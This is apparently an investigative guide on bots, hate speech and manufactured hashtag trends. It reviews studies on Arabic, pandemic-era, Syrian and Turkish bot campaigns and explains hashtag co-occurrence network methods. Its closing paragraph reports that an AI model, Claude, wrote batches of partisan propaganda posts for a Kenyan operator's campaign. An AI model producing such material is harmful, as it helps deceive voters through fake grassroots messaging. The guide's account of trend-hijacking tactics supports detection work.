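The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, activists and civic groups. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, they criticised candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of France. The network ran anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant campaigns in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. It also posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. This range of subjects fits a business with several clients better than a group with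 one cause.

Clusters of automated accounts commented on the main accounts' posts, in an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". Besides making those posts look popular, the AI-written comments may have made prejudice look normal. Albadi and colleagues cite research showing that people adjust their prejudice to what seems acceptable around them. A French user who sees thirty apparent neighbours agreeing with an anti-Muslim post may conclude that people in their town share that view. The comments needn't be hateful to have this effect. "So true, thank you for saying it" would get a positive sentiment score, and a hate speech classifier would not flag it.

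Meta clearly describes which groups the campaigns attacked but says less about who saw the campaigns. It doesn't say how many followers were Muslims, immigrants or other fake accounts. Meta removes such networks for deception and coordination, whatever they post, so its report doesn't show how many of the messages were hate speech.

### Religious hatred in Arabic

Albadi and colleagues examined who wrote religious hatred on Arabic Twitter. They started with 6,000 tweets from November 2017, found by searching for neutral names of six religious groups. Paid workers labelled 42.1 per cent of the tweets as hateful. The share was about 60 per cent for tweets that mentioned Jews, 56 per cent for atheists, 50 per cent for Shia Muslims and 12 per cent for Sunni Muslims. The overall figure depends on the mix of groups in the sample, so it isn't an estimate for all Arabic tweets about religion.

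They next selected 1,750 accounts that had posted more hateful than non-hateful tweets in this collection. Two Arabic-speaking researchers scored 450 of these from 0 to 5 for signs of automation, spending about 15 minutes on each. They counted 77 accounts as bots. These had written 109 of the sample's 555 hateful tweets, which is 20 per cent. (The article says 22.6 per cent, but this doesn't match its own counts.)

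Albadi and colleagues then trained a program on the hand-scored accounts and applied it to the others. Across the 1,747 accounts still available, bots wrote 10.76 per cent of the hateful tweets and people wrote the rest.

The 20 per cent figure is probably the better estimate. The researchers chose the 450 accounts to represent the whole set, and 17 per cent of them were bots. Among the other 1,297 accounts, the program found only 108 bots, or about 8 per cent. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the program probably missed about half the bots.

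Both estimates may be too low, because the researchers excluded 543 accounts that Twitter had already suspended. But some of the apparent bots could be people. Many Arabic users let an app post prayers or verses from the Quran for them, and 44 per cent of the suspected bots posted mainly prayers. The human scorers knew about these apps, but Botometer didn't allow for them.

The bots wrote slightly more hateful tweets per account than people did, 1.29 against 1.26. The study looked only at accounts that had already posted hate, so these averages don't show whether a typical bot is more hateful than a typical person. They also don't measure how many people saw the tweets. The bots averaged 81,000 followers and the humans 7,500, but a few very large accounts dominated the bots' average, and many of their followers looked fake.

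### Bots and hate during the pandemic

Between 5 March and 19 May 2020, Uyheng and Carley collected 12 million tweets about the coronavirus pandemic in the United States and 15 million about the pandemic in the Philippines. They scored each tweet for hate and each account for automation, then compared the two countries.

The correlation between an account's bot score and its average hate score was close to zero in both the United States (−0.016) and the Philippines (−0.024). The results for individual tweets were similar. In the American data, the accounts that both interacted most and posted a lot of hate belonged to people.

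Uyheng and Carley also looked for groups within each day's interaction network. They report that bots went with more hate in groups that were dense and, in the United States, isolated. Density is the share of possible links between members that actually exist. They measured isolation with the E/I index, which is −1 if members interact only with one another and +1 if they interact only with outsiders. According to their final model for the United States:

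change in hate score per unit of bot score = −0.103 + 0.065 × density − 0.074 × E/I

Even in a completely isolated group, this is positive only if the density exceeds about 0.45. In a group of 100 accounts, the average member would have to interact with about 44 others in one day. The finding therefore mostly applies to small, tightly connected groups. In the Philippines, the density threshold is at least 0.31.

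In the simplest model, groups with higher bot scores were slightly less hateful in both countries, so the abstract's statement that bot activity "is linked to higher hate in both countries" is too broad. Where the link is positive, the bots may have encouraged the hate, or their operators may have chosen groups that were already hateful.

The most hateful accounts mentioned race and nationality most often in the United States and politics most often in the Philippines. Bots and humans in each country mentioned the four types of identity in nearly the same order of frequency. These mentions give only a rough idea of the targets, because an account can mention a group without attacking it. Categories can also overlap. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Role of Narratives and Networks in the Spread of Online Hate* describes how Philippine election posts combined political and religious stories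 to mobilise hate.

A later study supports the idea that bots provoke hate without writing most of it. *How Bots Manipulated Online Hate in the Pandemic* (Uyheng and Bellutta, 2022) covers hundreds of thousands of tweets about racism from March and August 2020. An increase in bots predicted more hate later, but bots and hate were not significantly related at the same moment. In March the hate mostly targeted people of Asian descent and came from humans, but by August more of it targeted American politicians and came from bots.

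They suggest that bots shared controversial information or brought opposing groups together, and that people then became hateful. But the order of events doesn't prove this. Bots can share news before people begin to argue about it, so their activity could predict hate without influencing it. Researchers could test this by comparing similar news stories that bots had shared to different degrees.

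### Hate and fake accounts on X after its sale

Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech and fake accounts on X from January 2022 to June 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, promising to defeat spam bots, and said in December that people were seeing less hate speech.

Using the word list and Perspective, Hickey and colleagues found about 50 per cent more English-language hate posts per week after the sale, while ordinary posts increased by 8 per cent. Hate speech's share of all posts therefore rose by about 38 per cent. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, by 260 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for racist slurs and about 30 per cent for homophobic ones. Hate posts also received 70 per cent more likes per week. The researchers used likes as a rough substitute for views because they had no view counts from before the sale.

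Hickey's earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), found that hate speech roughly doubled just after the sale. The newer study found a smaller increase. It left out an insult for people with intellectual disabilities because many posts used it against people outside that group. Hickey and colleagues think the increase was smaller most likely because of this omission and because hate speech was already higher in the weeks just before the sale.

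The researchers also looked for accounts that used identical series of hashtags, reposted the same things or posted at the same times. The activity of these accounts didn't change significantly. Bot scores rose in random samples of 100 accounts from before and after the sale, but they didn't rise significantly when the researchers sampled posts instead. The number of bots may have increased without an increase in how much bots posted overall.

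This is good evidence against the claim that hate and fake accounts had declined, but the researchers measured the two separately and never counted how many hate posts came from bots. They also can't say that Musk's policies caused the increase, which began shortly before he took over.

### Whether bots sound different from people

According to the abstract of Ng's thesis, bots and humans use similar levels of moral and emotional language, which appears to contradict the idea that bots are especially inflammatory. The abstract says they differ mainly in how they coordinate, where they sit in the network and how they exploit readers' biases.

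In every event examined in Ng's chapter on language, bots used significantly more abusive words and swear words than people did, while people used more positive words. People generally used more emotional language, but bots used more during the 2019 Canadian and 2020 American elections. Bots also exaggerated what people were saying. For example, when Americans discussed shooting down a Chinese balloon in 2023, bots put more emphasis on going to war.

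These findings can be reconciled, because bots and humans may use similar amounts of emotional language overall while one group swears more. In millions of posts, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Abuse isn't necessarily hate, since people can swear at a politician without attacking a group. The results also depend on the bot detector, because mislabelling people as bots makes the two groups look more alike. Ng's findings are a reason not to treat angry language as a sign of automation, but they don't show that bots in a particular campaign were harmless.

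### How much of the hate comes from people

People wrote most of the hate in the studies that allow an estimate. They wrote 80 to 89 per cent of it in the Arabic data. Uyheng and Carley don't give a share, but bots wrote 26 per cent of the American tweets and 22 per cent of the Philippine ones, and those tweets were about as hateful as people's. People therefore wrote roughly three-quarters of the hate in both countries. The main exception is the shift that Uyheng and Bellutta found in August 2020, though they don't give exact shares.

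Errors in both the bot detector and the hate classifier affect these estimates. The estimates also cover 2017 and 2020, before language models made it easy to write abuse in any dialect. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

Counting only the accounts that write hateful posts misses fake accounts that repost hateful posts by real people, so an investigator should also record who reposted each hateful post and how early. But on X, reposts made up only 19 per cent of the hate posts that Hickey and colleagues collected, compared with 55 per cent of ordinary posts. Most of the hate posts were replies or original posts, so accounts that only repost could have supplied at most a fifth of them.

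## Building and reading a hashtag network

With a hashtag co-occurrence network, an investigator can get an overview of what each of two opposing groups discusses without reading all of their thousands of posts. Each point in the network is a hashtag, and a link joins any two hashtags that appear in the same post. In *The Twitter Explorer*, Pournaki, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2021) built one from posts about Brexit collected shortly before the British election of December 2019. Tags such as #votetactically and #VoteConservative pointed to the campaign, while #QAnon and #DeepStateCorruption pointed to smaller discussions of conspiracy theories.

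In their Catalan study, Stella and colleagues called hashtag networks "a powerful proxy of the cognitive profile of users". Drawing on psychology, they interpreted the links between hashtags as showing how people associate ideas.

### From word association to hashtags

In a free association task, a psychologist gives people a word such as "pen" and asks for the first words that come to mind. Many people say "paper" or "pencil". *Cognitive Networks for Knowledge Modeling* (Haim and Stella, 2026) describes the largest collection of such answers, Small World of Words, which covers 17 languages and contains more than 700,000 links between 40,000 English words. Psychologists call a network of concepts and their associations a cognitive network.

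These networks can predict how people behave in other tasks. People recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one, and one study found that response time rose steadily with the number of links separating the two words. A method based on which words occur near each other in ordinary texts predicted the times slightly better. Word use in texts therefore carries information about associations, which gives some support to studying hashtags the same way.

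But people choose hashtags for different reasons. Someone who says "paper" in a free-association experiment has little to gain from the answer, while someone who adds #police to a post may want more people to find it or may be copying a friend. A retweet repeats the original author's hashtags, whatever the retweeter associates with them. Hashtags are therefore even less direct evidence than free associations, which Haim and Stella point out are themselves indirect because nobody can observe the links in a person's mind.

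### Building one network per group

The procedure has six steps:

1. Clean the hashtags by ignoring capital letters and merging different spellings of the same tag.
2. Link every pair of hashtags that appears in the same post.
3. Give each link a weight, usually the number of posts that contain both hashtags.
4. Build a separate network for each group of accounts.
5. Rank the hashtags in each network by importance, and look for those that rank high in one group and low in the other.
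6. Sort the links into those that only bots posted, those that only people posted, and those that both posted.

Hashtags are hard to clean because different words can have similar spellings. Radicioni, Pavan and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing Twitter Semantic Networks*, studied 1.2 million tweets about the Italian election of March 2018. They merged hashtags with a small edit distance, which is the number of letters one must add, delete or replace to turn one word into another. This method correctly merges #independence with #independance, but it could also merge #vote with #note, which are just as close. Their own check found errors in less than 1 per cent of the final hashtags.

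The groups in step 4 should be based on something other than hashtags. If an investigator groups accounts by their hashtags and then finds that the groups use different hashtags, the result is circular. Radicioni and colleagues grouped accounts by whom they retweeted. They found three communities without fixing the number in advance, and these matched the election's three main political camps.

In step 5, ranks are easier to compare than raw numbers, because a group that posts twice as much will usually have more links between its hashtags.

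### Degree, strength and closeness

Three common measures of a hashtag's importance are easiest to see in a tiny example. Suppose a group has written four posts with these hashtags:

- #vote #freedom
- #vote #freedom #police
- #police #shame
- #vote #police

This gives four links. The links from #vote to #freedom and from #vote to #police each have a weight of 2, because each pair appears in two posts. The links from #freedom to #police and from #police to #shame each have a weight of 1.

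A hashtag's degree is the number of other hashtags it is linked to. Its strength is the sum of the weights of those links. Closeness measures how few steps separate it from all the others:

closeness = (N − 1) / (sum of the distances to all other hashtags)

A hashtag's closeness is N − 1 divided by the sum of its distances to the other hashtags, where N is the number of hashtags in the connected network and distance is the smallest number of links between two hashtags. #vote is one link from #freedom and #police and two links from #shame, so its closeness is 3 / (1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. #police is one link from every other hashtag, so its closeness is 1, the highest possible value.

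Now suppose a bot wrote the third post. The table shows the measures with and without it.

| Hashtag | Degree, all posts | Strength, all posts | Closeness, all posts | Degree, without bot | Strength, without bot | Closeness, without bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #police | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| #vote | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| #freedom | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| #shame | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | – | – | – |

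Without the bot's post, #shame disappears and #police loses its lead. The three remaining hashtags have the same degree and closeness, and #vote has the greatest strength. To someone who took the networks as a picture of what the group was thinking, the first would suggest that the group was preoccupied with the police and ashamed of something, and the second would suggest that it wanted to vote.

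In a real network with thousands of hashtags, one post will hardly ever change which hashtag is most important, but it can easily create a link between two rare ones. This makes links that only bots posted hard to interpret. In Catalonia, bots wrote 23.6 per cent of all posts. Even if they combined hashtags exactly as people did, a link that appeared in only one post would have about a 24 per cent chance of coming from a bot. The chance that only bots posted a link would be about 6 per cent if it appeared in two independent posts, and less than 0.1 per cent if it appeared in five.

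The pro-independence group's network had 29,694 links. If half of them appeared in only one post, and bots wrote the same share of those posts as of others, about 3,500 links would come only from bots by chance. An investigator should therefore report how many posts and accounts produced each "bots only" link, and ignore links that appear only once or twice.

### Bots' hashtags during the pandemic

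Suarez-Lledo and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison of bots and people in *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots*, published in *JMIR Infodemiology*. They collected English posts with #covid19, #coronavirus or one of two similar hashtags between March and June 2020. They kept 107,173 posts on subjects that often attracted misinformation, such as vaccines, 5G, Bill Gates and hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment that Donald Trump had recommended. More than half were about vaccines.

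The researchers counted an account as a bot if Botometer scored it above 0.8, and they left out accounts that openly declared themselves bots. Bots wrote 14.8 per cent of the posts. For each subject, the researchers built a hashtag network and divided it with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of points with more links among themselves than chance would produce.

Bots often combined hashtags of Trump's movement, such as #kag with #maga (from his slogans "Keep America Great" and "Make America Great Again") or #kag with #qanon. In posts about vaccines, the group of hashtags with the most bots included news and country names as well as #wuhanvirus and #bioweapon. The hashtags #vaccineswork and #worldimmunizationweek were more typical of other accounts.

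These differences don't necessarily show how bots differ from ordinary people. Most of the other accounts' posts about vaccines came from health ministries, the World Health Organization and similar bodies, which naturally used official slogans. The bots also didn't all promote the same side. Some combined #trump with #votebluetosaveamerica, or #donthecon with #trumplies.

In the table of the most common pairs, the labels for bots and nonbots contradict the text. For example, the table lists #kag with #maga under nonbots. The labels were probably swapped, because the counts under "bots" add up to 3,459 and those under "nonbots" to 665, although bots wrote less than a fifth as many posts as the other accounts.

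The percentages in this table are shares of the ten most common hashtag pairs, not of all posts. The pair #hydroxychloroquine and #trump has 20 per cent in one column and 14 per cent in the other. With the labels corrected, it appeared in about 0.8 per cent of the bots' posts and 0.5 per cent of other accounts' posts.

Some of the counts are small enough that one account could have produced them. Bots posted #kag with #maga 53 times in three months, or about once every two days. Among the other accounts, the three possible pairs of #digitalvirus, #policestate and #prisonearth each appeared in exactly 280 posts. The same 280 posts probably contained all three hashtags, and they may have been copies or retweets of a single message.

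Suarez-Lledo and colleagues don't describe testing whether chance could explain the differences, for example by shuffling the bot and nonbot labels among the accounts. Until someone runs such a test, the study provides a useful list of hashtags to investigate, but weak evidence that bots as a whole framed the pandemic differently.

### A group's ideas or a few busy accounts

Counting posts can mislead even when there are no bots. Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016), in *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, used a hashtag network to study the 2016 US presidential election. The network separated into two clear clusters, one of hashtags for Trump or against Hillary Clinton, and the other of hashtags for Clinton or against Trump.

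| | Trump's side | Clinton's side |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with one side's hashtags only | 9.6 million | 3.0 million |
| Users who posted them | 538,720 | 393,829 |
| Tweets per user | about 18 | about 8 |

Trump's side had more than three times as many tweets but only about 1.4 times as many users. The researchers then trained a program on these tweets and used it to classify the other users in their data, most of whom had never posted such a hashtag. The program found more Clinton supporters than Trump supporters. Counting hashtagged posts would therefore have given the wrong answer about opinion among Twitter's users, and it is an even less reliable guide to opinion among voters.

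In some debates, a hashtag network leaves out most of what people wrote. A post needs at least two hashtags to create a link, and only about 38 per cent of the Italian election tweets contained even one.

The simplest correction is to weight each link by the number of accounts that posted it instead of the number of posts. If 4 accounts used #police with #shame in 500 posts, and 280 accounts used #vote with #freedom in 300 posts, the first link is stronger when weighted by posts, but the second is stronger when weighted by accounts. Radicioni and colleagues used a variation of this, recording whether an account had used a hashtag on a given day, however often, and looking for hashtags that the same accounts had used, even in different posts.

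This protects the network from a few very busy accounts, but not from an operator with 1,000 accounts that each post once. The investigator still needs to find accounts that act together and check how the network changes when they are removed.

### How the search shapes the network

Researchers usually collect posts by searching for certain hashtags, and the search itself makes those hashtags look important. Suppose the investigator in the small example had found the four posts by searching for #referendum, so that every post contained that tag. #referendum would have a degree of 4 and a closeness of 1, the same as #police, but its strength of 9 would be the highest, above the 7 of #police and #vote. It would also create short paths between hashtags that have nothing else in common.

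*The topology of a discussion* (2014), a study of the Occupy Wall Street movement, removed #Occupy before building the network because the tag appeared in most of the collected tweets and would have linked almost everything. The methods section of the Catalan article doesn't mention removing its seven search terms.

A search term still affects which posts are in the sample after it is removed from the network. The Catalan search included the supporters' slogan #votarem but none of their opponents' slogans. It would have collected a supporter's post whose only hashtags were #votarem and #freedom, but missed an opponent's post whose only hashtags were an opposing slogan and #constitution. The opponents' network could then look thin or vague because the search had missed their most distinctive posts. One way to check for this is to add the most common hashtags from the first search as search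 terms, collect posts again, and see whether the main results change.

The platform may also omit matching posts. Pournaki and colleagues warn that results from Twitter's search interface, which the Catalan study used, were incomplete and depended on a filter Twitter didn't explain. They cite earlier research that found the filter mostly removed duplicates and strong language. If it did so in 2017, the results would have left out some of the posts most relevant to a study of bots and inflammatory content.

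### Weak links and chance

An investigator can remove accidental links by requiring each pair of hashtags to appear together in a minimum number of posts, but the minimum chosen affects the result. In the small example, requiring two posts removes #shame and leaves #vote at the centre, just as removing the bot's post did. If a person had written that post, the rule would have removed a real opinion.

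Stella and colleagues mentioned co-occurrence networks as an example of this problem, but their own hashtag networks included every pair of hashtags that appeared together in at least one post. *#RoeOverturned* (2023), which describes a collection of tweets about abortion in the United States, left out pairs that appeared together fewer than 500 times. This threshold keeps the main slogans but would hide a small campaign.

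A fixed minimum also treats popular and rare hashtags alike. Two popular hashtags will share many users by chance, so a better method compares the number they share with the number expected:

expected shared accounts = (accounts using A × accounts using B) / all accounts

If 100 of 1,000 accounts used #police and 200 used #vote, about 20 would be expected to use both by chance. An overlap of 22 would give no reason to link the hashtags, but an overlap of 60 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The strictest baseline that Radicioni and colleagues used also adjusts for how many hashtags each account posted, because an account that uses fifty will connect many of them by accident.

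This test must be stricter when there are many possible pairs. *Italian Twitter semantic network during the Covid-19 epidemic* (2021) used a similar method and found 90,560 links among 5,666 hashtags. That many hashtags form about 16 million pairs. Accepting every pair with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance could have produced up to 800,000 accidental links, so Radicioni and colleagues made their test stricter.

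Removing weak links can also uncover patterns. Fudolig, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment and structure in word co-occurrence networks on Twitter*, studied words in tweets with #imwithher or #crookedhillary from the 2016 campaign. In the full network, positive and negative words showed no tendency to appear with words of the same sentiment, and most words appeared mainly with neutral ones. After removing the less important links, the researchers found groups of words with recognisable themes, and the average happiness of each group's words matched its theme. Investigators should therefore try several thresholds and rely on the results that appear at most of them.

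### Irony and hijacked hashtags

Statistical tests can show that two hashtags are associated, but not what a post's writer thinks of either. A post with #vaccines and #billgates could repeat a conspiracy theory, mock it or report on it. Suarez-Lledo and colleagues found that people often used #prisonearth ironically to make fun of false rumours. In their hydroxychloroquine network, #worstpresidentinhistory was in the same group as #maga because supporters and opponents of Trump were both writing about him.

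A neutral hashtag can look partisan for similar reasons. In the abortion data, #scotus (Supreme Court of the United States) fell into the pro-choice group because it appeared more often with pro-choice hashtags than with pro-life ones. This doesn't mean someone who posts #scotus supports abortion rights.

Opponents can also hijack a hashtag by filling it with their own posts. If opponents of Catalan independence had posted #votarem with #shame thousands of times, a network of the whole debate would have linked the two hashtags, even though supporters made no such association. Building a separate network for each group helps if the groups are based on retweets or other behaviour, unless the hijackers are bots that retweet supporters to get into their group.

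Advertisers also hijack hashtags, often by adding a long list of popular ones to a post. A post with k hashtags adds k − 1 to the strength of each. The investigator can instead weight each of the post's links by 1/(k − 1), so that the post adds only 1 to each hashtag's strength, regardless of k.

The best way to check what a link means is to read the posts behind it. For each link that matters to the conclusion, an investigator can draw 50 posts at random and have two people independently record whether each is sincere, critical, ironic or unrelated. If 40 of the 50 are sincere, the true share of sincere posts is probably between about 70 and 90 per cent. The coders shouldn't know which posts came from suspected bots, since that could influence their judgement. Pournaki and colleagues built their tool to encourage this kind of reading, using the network to help choose which posts to read.

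### From hashtags to whole sentences

Hashtags have no grammar. A post with #police and #voters might say that the police hit voters or that voters hit the police. Textual forma mentis networks, which Massimo Stella introduced in 2020, use whole sentences instead. (*Forma mentis* is Latin for "mindset".) A program builds the network in three stages:

1. It analyses the grammar of each sentence and links meaningful words that are closely related in it. In "The police, who arrived before nine, hit voters", it can link "police" to "hit" although four words separate them.
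2. It adds links between synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database.
3. It labels each word as positive, negative or neutral, using ratings that people gave the words in earlier studies.

The program can also count how many of a word's neighbours evoke emotions such as fear, anger or trust. To do this, it replaces negated words with their opposites, so "not happy" becomes "unhappy". The links still have no direction, so they don't show who hit whom, and irony remains a problem.

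Stella (2020), in *Text-mining forma mentis networks reconstruct public perception of the STEM gender gap*, first tested the method on a booklet of seven short scientific texts. The method usually picked out words related to each text's subject. He checked this by measuring how far these words were from the subject in a network of free associations from 59 researchers. The median distance was 3.1 links, compared with 3.7 for words chosen from shuffled networks. The difference is real but modest, and carefully edited science writing is easier to analyse than tweets.

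He then applied the method to 10,384 tweets about women in science from October 2019. The resulting network had 3,005 concepts and 28,004 links, 3,311 of them between synonyms. Its clustering, a measure of how often a word's neighbours are also linked to one another, was 0.33, about twice the value in random networks. "Woman" had mostly positive neighbours, such as "success" and "leader", but also "lone" and "cry".

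Positive words had a median of nine links, compared with four for negative words, though the exact figures are uncertain because Stella's counts of positive, negative and neutral words add up to 3,418, more than the total number of concepts. He concluded that Twitter users generally had a positive attitude to the subject. But anyone who writes about careers in science is likely to use words such as "learn" and "award", even to complain that women don't get awards. Comparing the tweets with others about scientific careers would show how much of the positive tone comes from the subject itself.

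Some associations come from a dictionary rather than from the tweets. "Hurt" had mostly negative neighbours, but Stella found that most of these were dictionary synonyms. In the tweets, grammatical links connected it to words such as "teach" and "health". An investigator should therefore examine the grammatical links separately before concluding what a group thinks.

### EmoAtlas and machine-written text

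The free program EmoAtlas builds these networks and measures emotions. *EmoAtlas* (Semeraro, Vilella and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program can analyse grammar in 18 languages. It detected anger in online posts with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.8 per cent for ChatGPT 3.5 and 89.9 per cent for BERT, an older language model that researchers train for such tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 is far behind current models, so this comparison no longer shows whether EmoAtlas is more accurate than current chatbots. EmoAtlas has the advantages of being fast and letting users see which words produced a score.

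*Textual forma mentis networks bridge language structure, emotional content and psychopathology levels* (2025) explains how EmoAtlas decides whether an emotion is unusually strong. It repeatedly draws random words from a list of emotional words and compares the text with these samples:

z = (words in the text that evoke the emotion − average in the random samples) / standard deviation of the random samples

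Suppose a text has 15 words that evoke anger, while the random samples have 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The text's anger score is then 2.3. EmoAtlas treats scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant, and a random text would get such a score for a given emotion about 5 per cent of the time. But EmoAtlas tests eight emotions, so if they were independent, about a third of random texts would have at least one significant score.

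Emotion scores are based on a comparison with random words, not with other texts on the same subject, so a calm news report about police violence may score high for fear simply because it describes what happened. To find out whether bots made a debate more fearful, an investigator should compare the bots' posts with people's posts about the same event on the same day.

Three recent studies use these tools on text written by language models, though none examines bots on social media. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (2026) compares the associations of almost 1,000 students with those of "digital twins", language models that stood in for them. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) uses EmoAtlas to compare simulated therapy sessions with real ones, but only loosely, because the simulations were in Italian and the real sessions in English. *Natural Language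 Processing Psychometrics* (2026) builds forma mentis networks from models' written explanations of their questionnaire answers.

Social bots still matter to anyone who reads a hashtag network as a group's mindset. Haim and Stella cite research that found negative associations with mathematics in language models' answers, similar to those of anxious students. A campaign run by language-model agents could likewise produce the associations of frightened voters or angry taxpayers, even if no such people had written any of the posts.

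## Checking whether a hashtag's popularity was manufactured

A hashtag network shows which tags appear together, but not how any of them became popular. Journalists and researchers often notice a hashtag only after it reaches a trending list, and a few hundred accounts may be enough to put it there.

### How a trending list ranks topics

Trending lists favour sudden increases over large totals. When users asked in 2010 why #wikileaks wasn't trending, Twitter said that conversation about it wasn't growing fast enough compared with an average day. X still looks for topics that are popular now, and treats the number of posts as only one factor.

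X doesn't publish its formula, but a simple one shows the principle:

surge = (posts this hour − usual posts per hour) / √(usual posts per hour)

Suppose #football usually gets 10,000 posts an hour and now gets 10,200, while #savethebridge usually gets 4 and now gets 400. #football scores 2 and #savethebridge scores 198, although #football has about 25 times as many posts. An operator with 400 bots could add only 4 points to #football's score but could produce the whole surge in #savethebridge.

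According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, software extracts phrases from posts, so a topic can trend without a hashtag. The software ignores new accounts with few followers, counts mentions over several lengths of time and scores each phrase. It then adjusts the list to each user's location and interests, and at one stage a match with those interests counts for 50 per cent more than the trend score. A screenshot of one user's list is therefore poor evidence that a whole country was discussing something. Investigators should instead record the list for a location, which X doesn't personalise, and the time.

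### Creating, hijacking and flooding

Operators can manipulate hashtags in at least three ways. They can create a trend by posting a new tag many times at once. They can hijack an existing tag by adding it to posts about something else to reach its audience. Or they can flood a tag with so much irrelevant material that the people using it can't find each other.

*Dissecting a Social Botnet* (Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald, 2016) describes a flood of posts by a botnet during the Syrian civil war. The researchers followed 130 accounts that posted in Arabic for 35 weeks in 2012, until Twitter suspended the botnet. About 15 of the accounts may have belonged to real people who had retweeted the bots. The researchers read roughly 1,000 of the botnet's posts and as many by other Arabic-speaking users. About 32 per cent of the botnet's posts had no clear connection to the war, compared with 3 per cent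 of the other users'.

Some posts tagged #Syria reported that Hurricane Sandy was approaching New York. Abokhodair and colleagues call this misdirection because it points readers to events elsewhere. Other posts covered harmless Syrian news, such as a plan to produce 25 short films, a tactic the researchers call smoke screening. They distinguish both tactics from astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for an opinion.

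By week 28 the botnet had 64 active core bots, and the median one posted 5,733 times that week. Together they probably wrote about 52,000 posts a day. The researchers' searches for Syria and its main cities collected between 150,000 and 500,000 posts a day, so the botnet may have supplied between a tenth and a third of the results.

Few people spread the botnet's posts. It got 181 of them into the weekly lists of the 100 most retweeted, but real users had apparently retweeted only 15 of these. A flood of posts can still succeed without retweets if it keeps people from finding news of the war, but the study has no data on how often that happened.

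Danaditya (2021), in *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats on Indonesian Digital Activism*, found several attempts to hijack hashtags such as #TolakInvestasiMiras ("reject alcohol investment"), which Indonesians were using to protest against a decree that allowed investment in alcoholic drinks. Some users added the tag to posts about Korean pop groups, but none of the unrelated topics attracted a large cluster of posts.

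A better-organised group used the protest to promote an Islamic state. Its accounts posted thousands of small variations on a few set messages, with random four-character tags such as #fa17. Of 3,591 tags in this group, 94 per cent appeared only once. The purpose of the random tags is unclear, but they may have kept spam filters from detecting copied posts. The Syrian botnet's main account had also added random tags, such as #wqz.

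A detector labelled 24 per cent of the accounts in this group as bots, compared with 21 per cent in the whole debate. Another 38 per cent of the group's accounts had disappeared, so the true share may have been higher. Even so, the random tags revealed the group much more clearly than the bot scores did.

Danaditya credits the group's bots with getting #MirasPangkalSejutaMaksiat ("liquor is the root of a million sins") onto Indonesia's trending list. But many real people also opposed the decree, and the study doesn't report how many of the tag's posts those people wrote, so the bots may only have helped it trend.

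### Fake trends in Turkey

The evidence of manufactured trends in Turkey is much stronger. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) signed up a new Twitter account for a free-follower scheme that they suspected of taking over its users' accounts. Over six months, the scheme used the account to publish 563 posts containing keywords that were about to trend, and it quickly deleted the posts.

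In a typical attack, many accounts posted the same keyword within a few minutes and deleted the posts within about ten minutes. Apart from the keyword, each post was a meaningless string of dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Twitter's software counted these posts without checking whether they still existed. When users clicked on the new trend, the fake posts were usually gone, and the attackers' customer could supply the first post that users saw.

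Elmas and colleagues searched for this pattern in a public archive of 1 per cent of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They counted a trend as attacked if the archive held at least four deleted posts of this kind (which implies about 400 across Twitter) and the attackers had deleted more than 45 per cent of such posts. Tested on trends the researchers had labelled by hand, this rule found 98.9 per cent of the attacks and produced no false positives.

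Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule found 19,485 different fake keywords and 108,682 accounts that promoted them. In the summer of 2019, attacks accounted for about 47 per cent of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five on an average day, and about 20 per cent of those reaching the worldwide top ten. The real figures may be higher, because a 1 per cent sample misses some attacks.

The attacks usually caused the trends rather than adding to existing ones. In 71 per cent of 1,650 cases, the attackers had deleted all their posts before the keyword trended. Attacked keywords reached the trending list about five minutes after the typical post, compared with 63 minutes for other trends.

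In a sample of 1,031 accounts, the researchers found 486 that weren't social bots in the usual sense, because they posted original, meaningful messages and held conversations. They suspect that most or all of these belonged to real people who had lost partial control of their accounts. Some accounts that openly supported the opposition had also posted, and then deleted, a hashtag meaning "We love Erdoğan". The researchers contacted 13 owners, who either hadn't known about the posting or felt unable to stop it. A detector that examined only posts that hadn't been deleted would have rated such accounts as human.

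The attackers sold trends to anyone who would pay. Of 6,566 fake keywords from 2019, about a third were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites, and 12 per cent were political. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the governing party and 80 for its main rival, so knowing which accounts pushed a slogan doesn't reveal who ordered it.

In September 2018 an attack put #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") on the trending list. The slogan caused a real controversy, and several academic studies attributed the hashtag to the public. Researchers who collected posts afterwards could have found thousands of sincere reactions and no trace of the accounts that started the hashtag.

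Elmas and colleagues warned Twitter in 2019 and 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same method and notes that attackers reuse their accounts. X's current description of trends doesn't mention deleted posts, so it is unclear whether the company has fixed the problem. The company's filter for new accounts wouldn't stop attackers who use real people's established accounts.

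### Two campaigns from 2026

A Kenyan operator had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and supplied the hashtags, including #PowerReliefKE. Claude returned the posts with character counts and sometimes a button to copy them all. The posts praised the energy minister and claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

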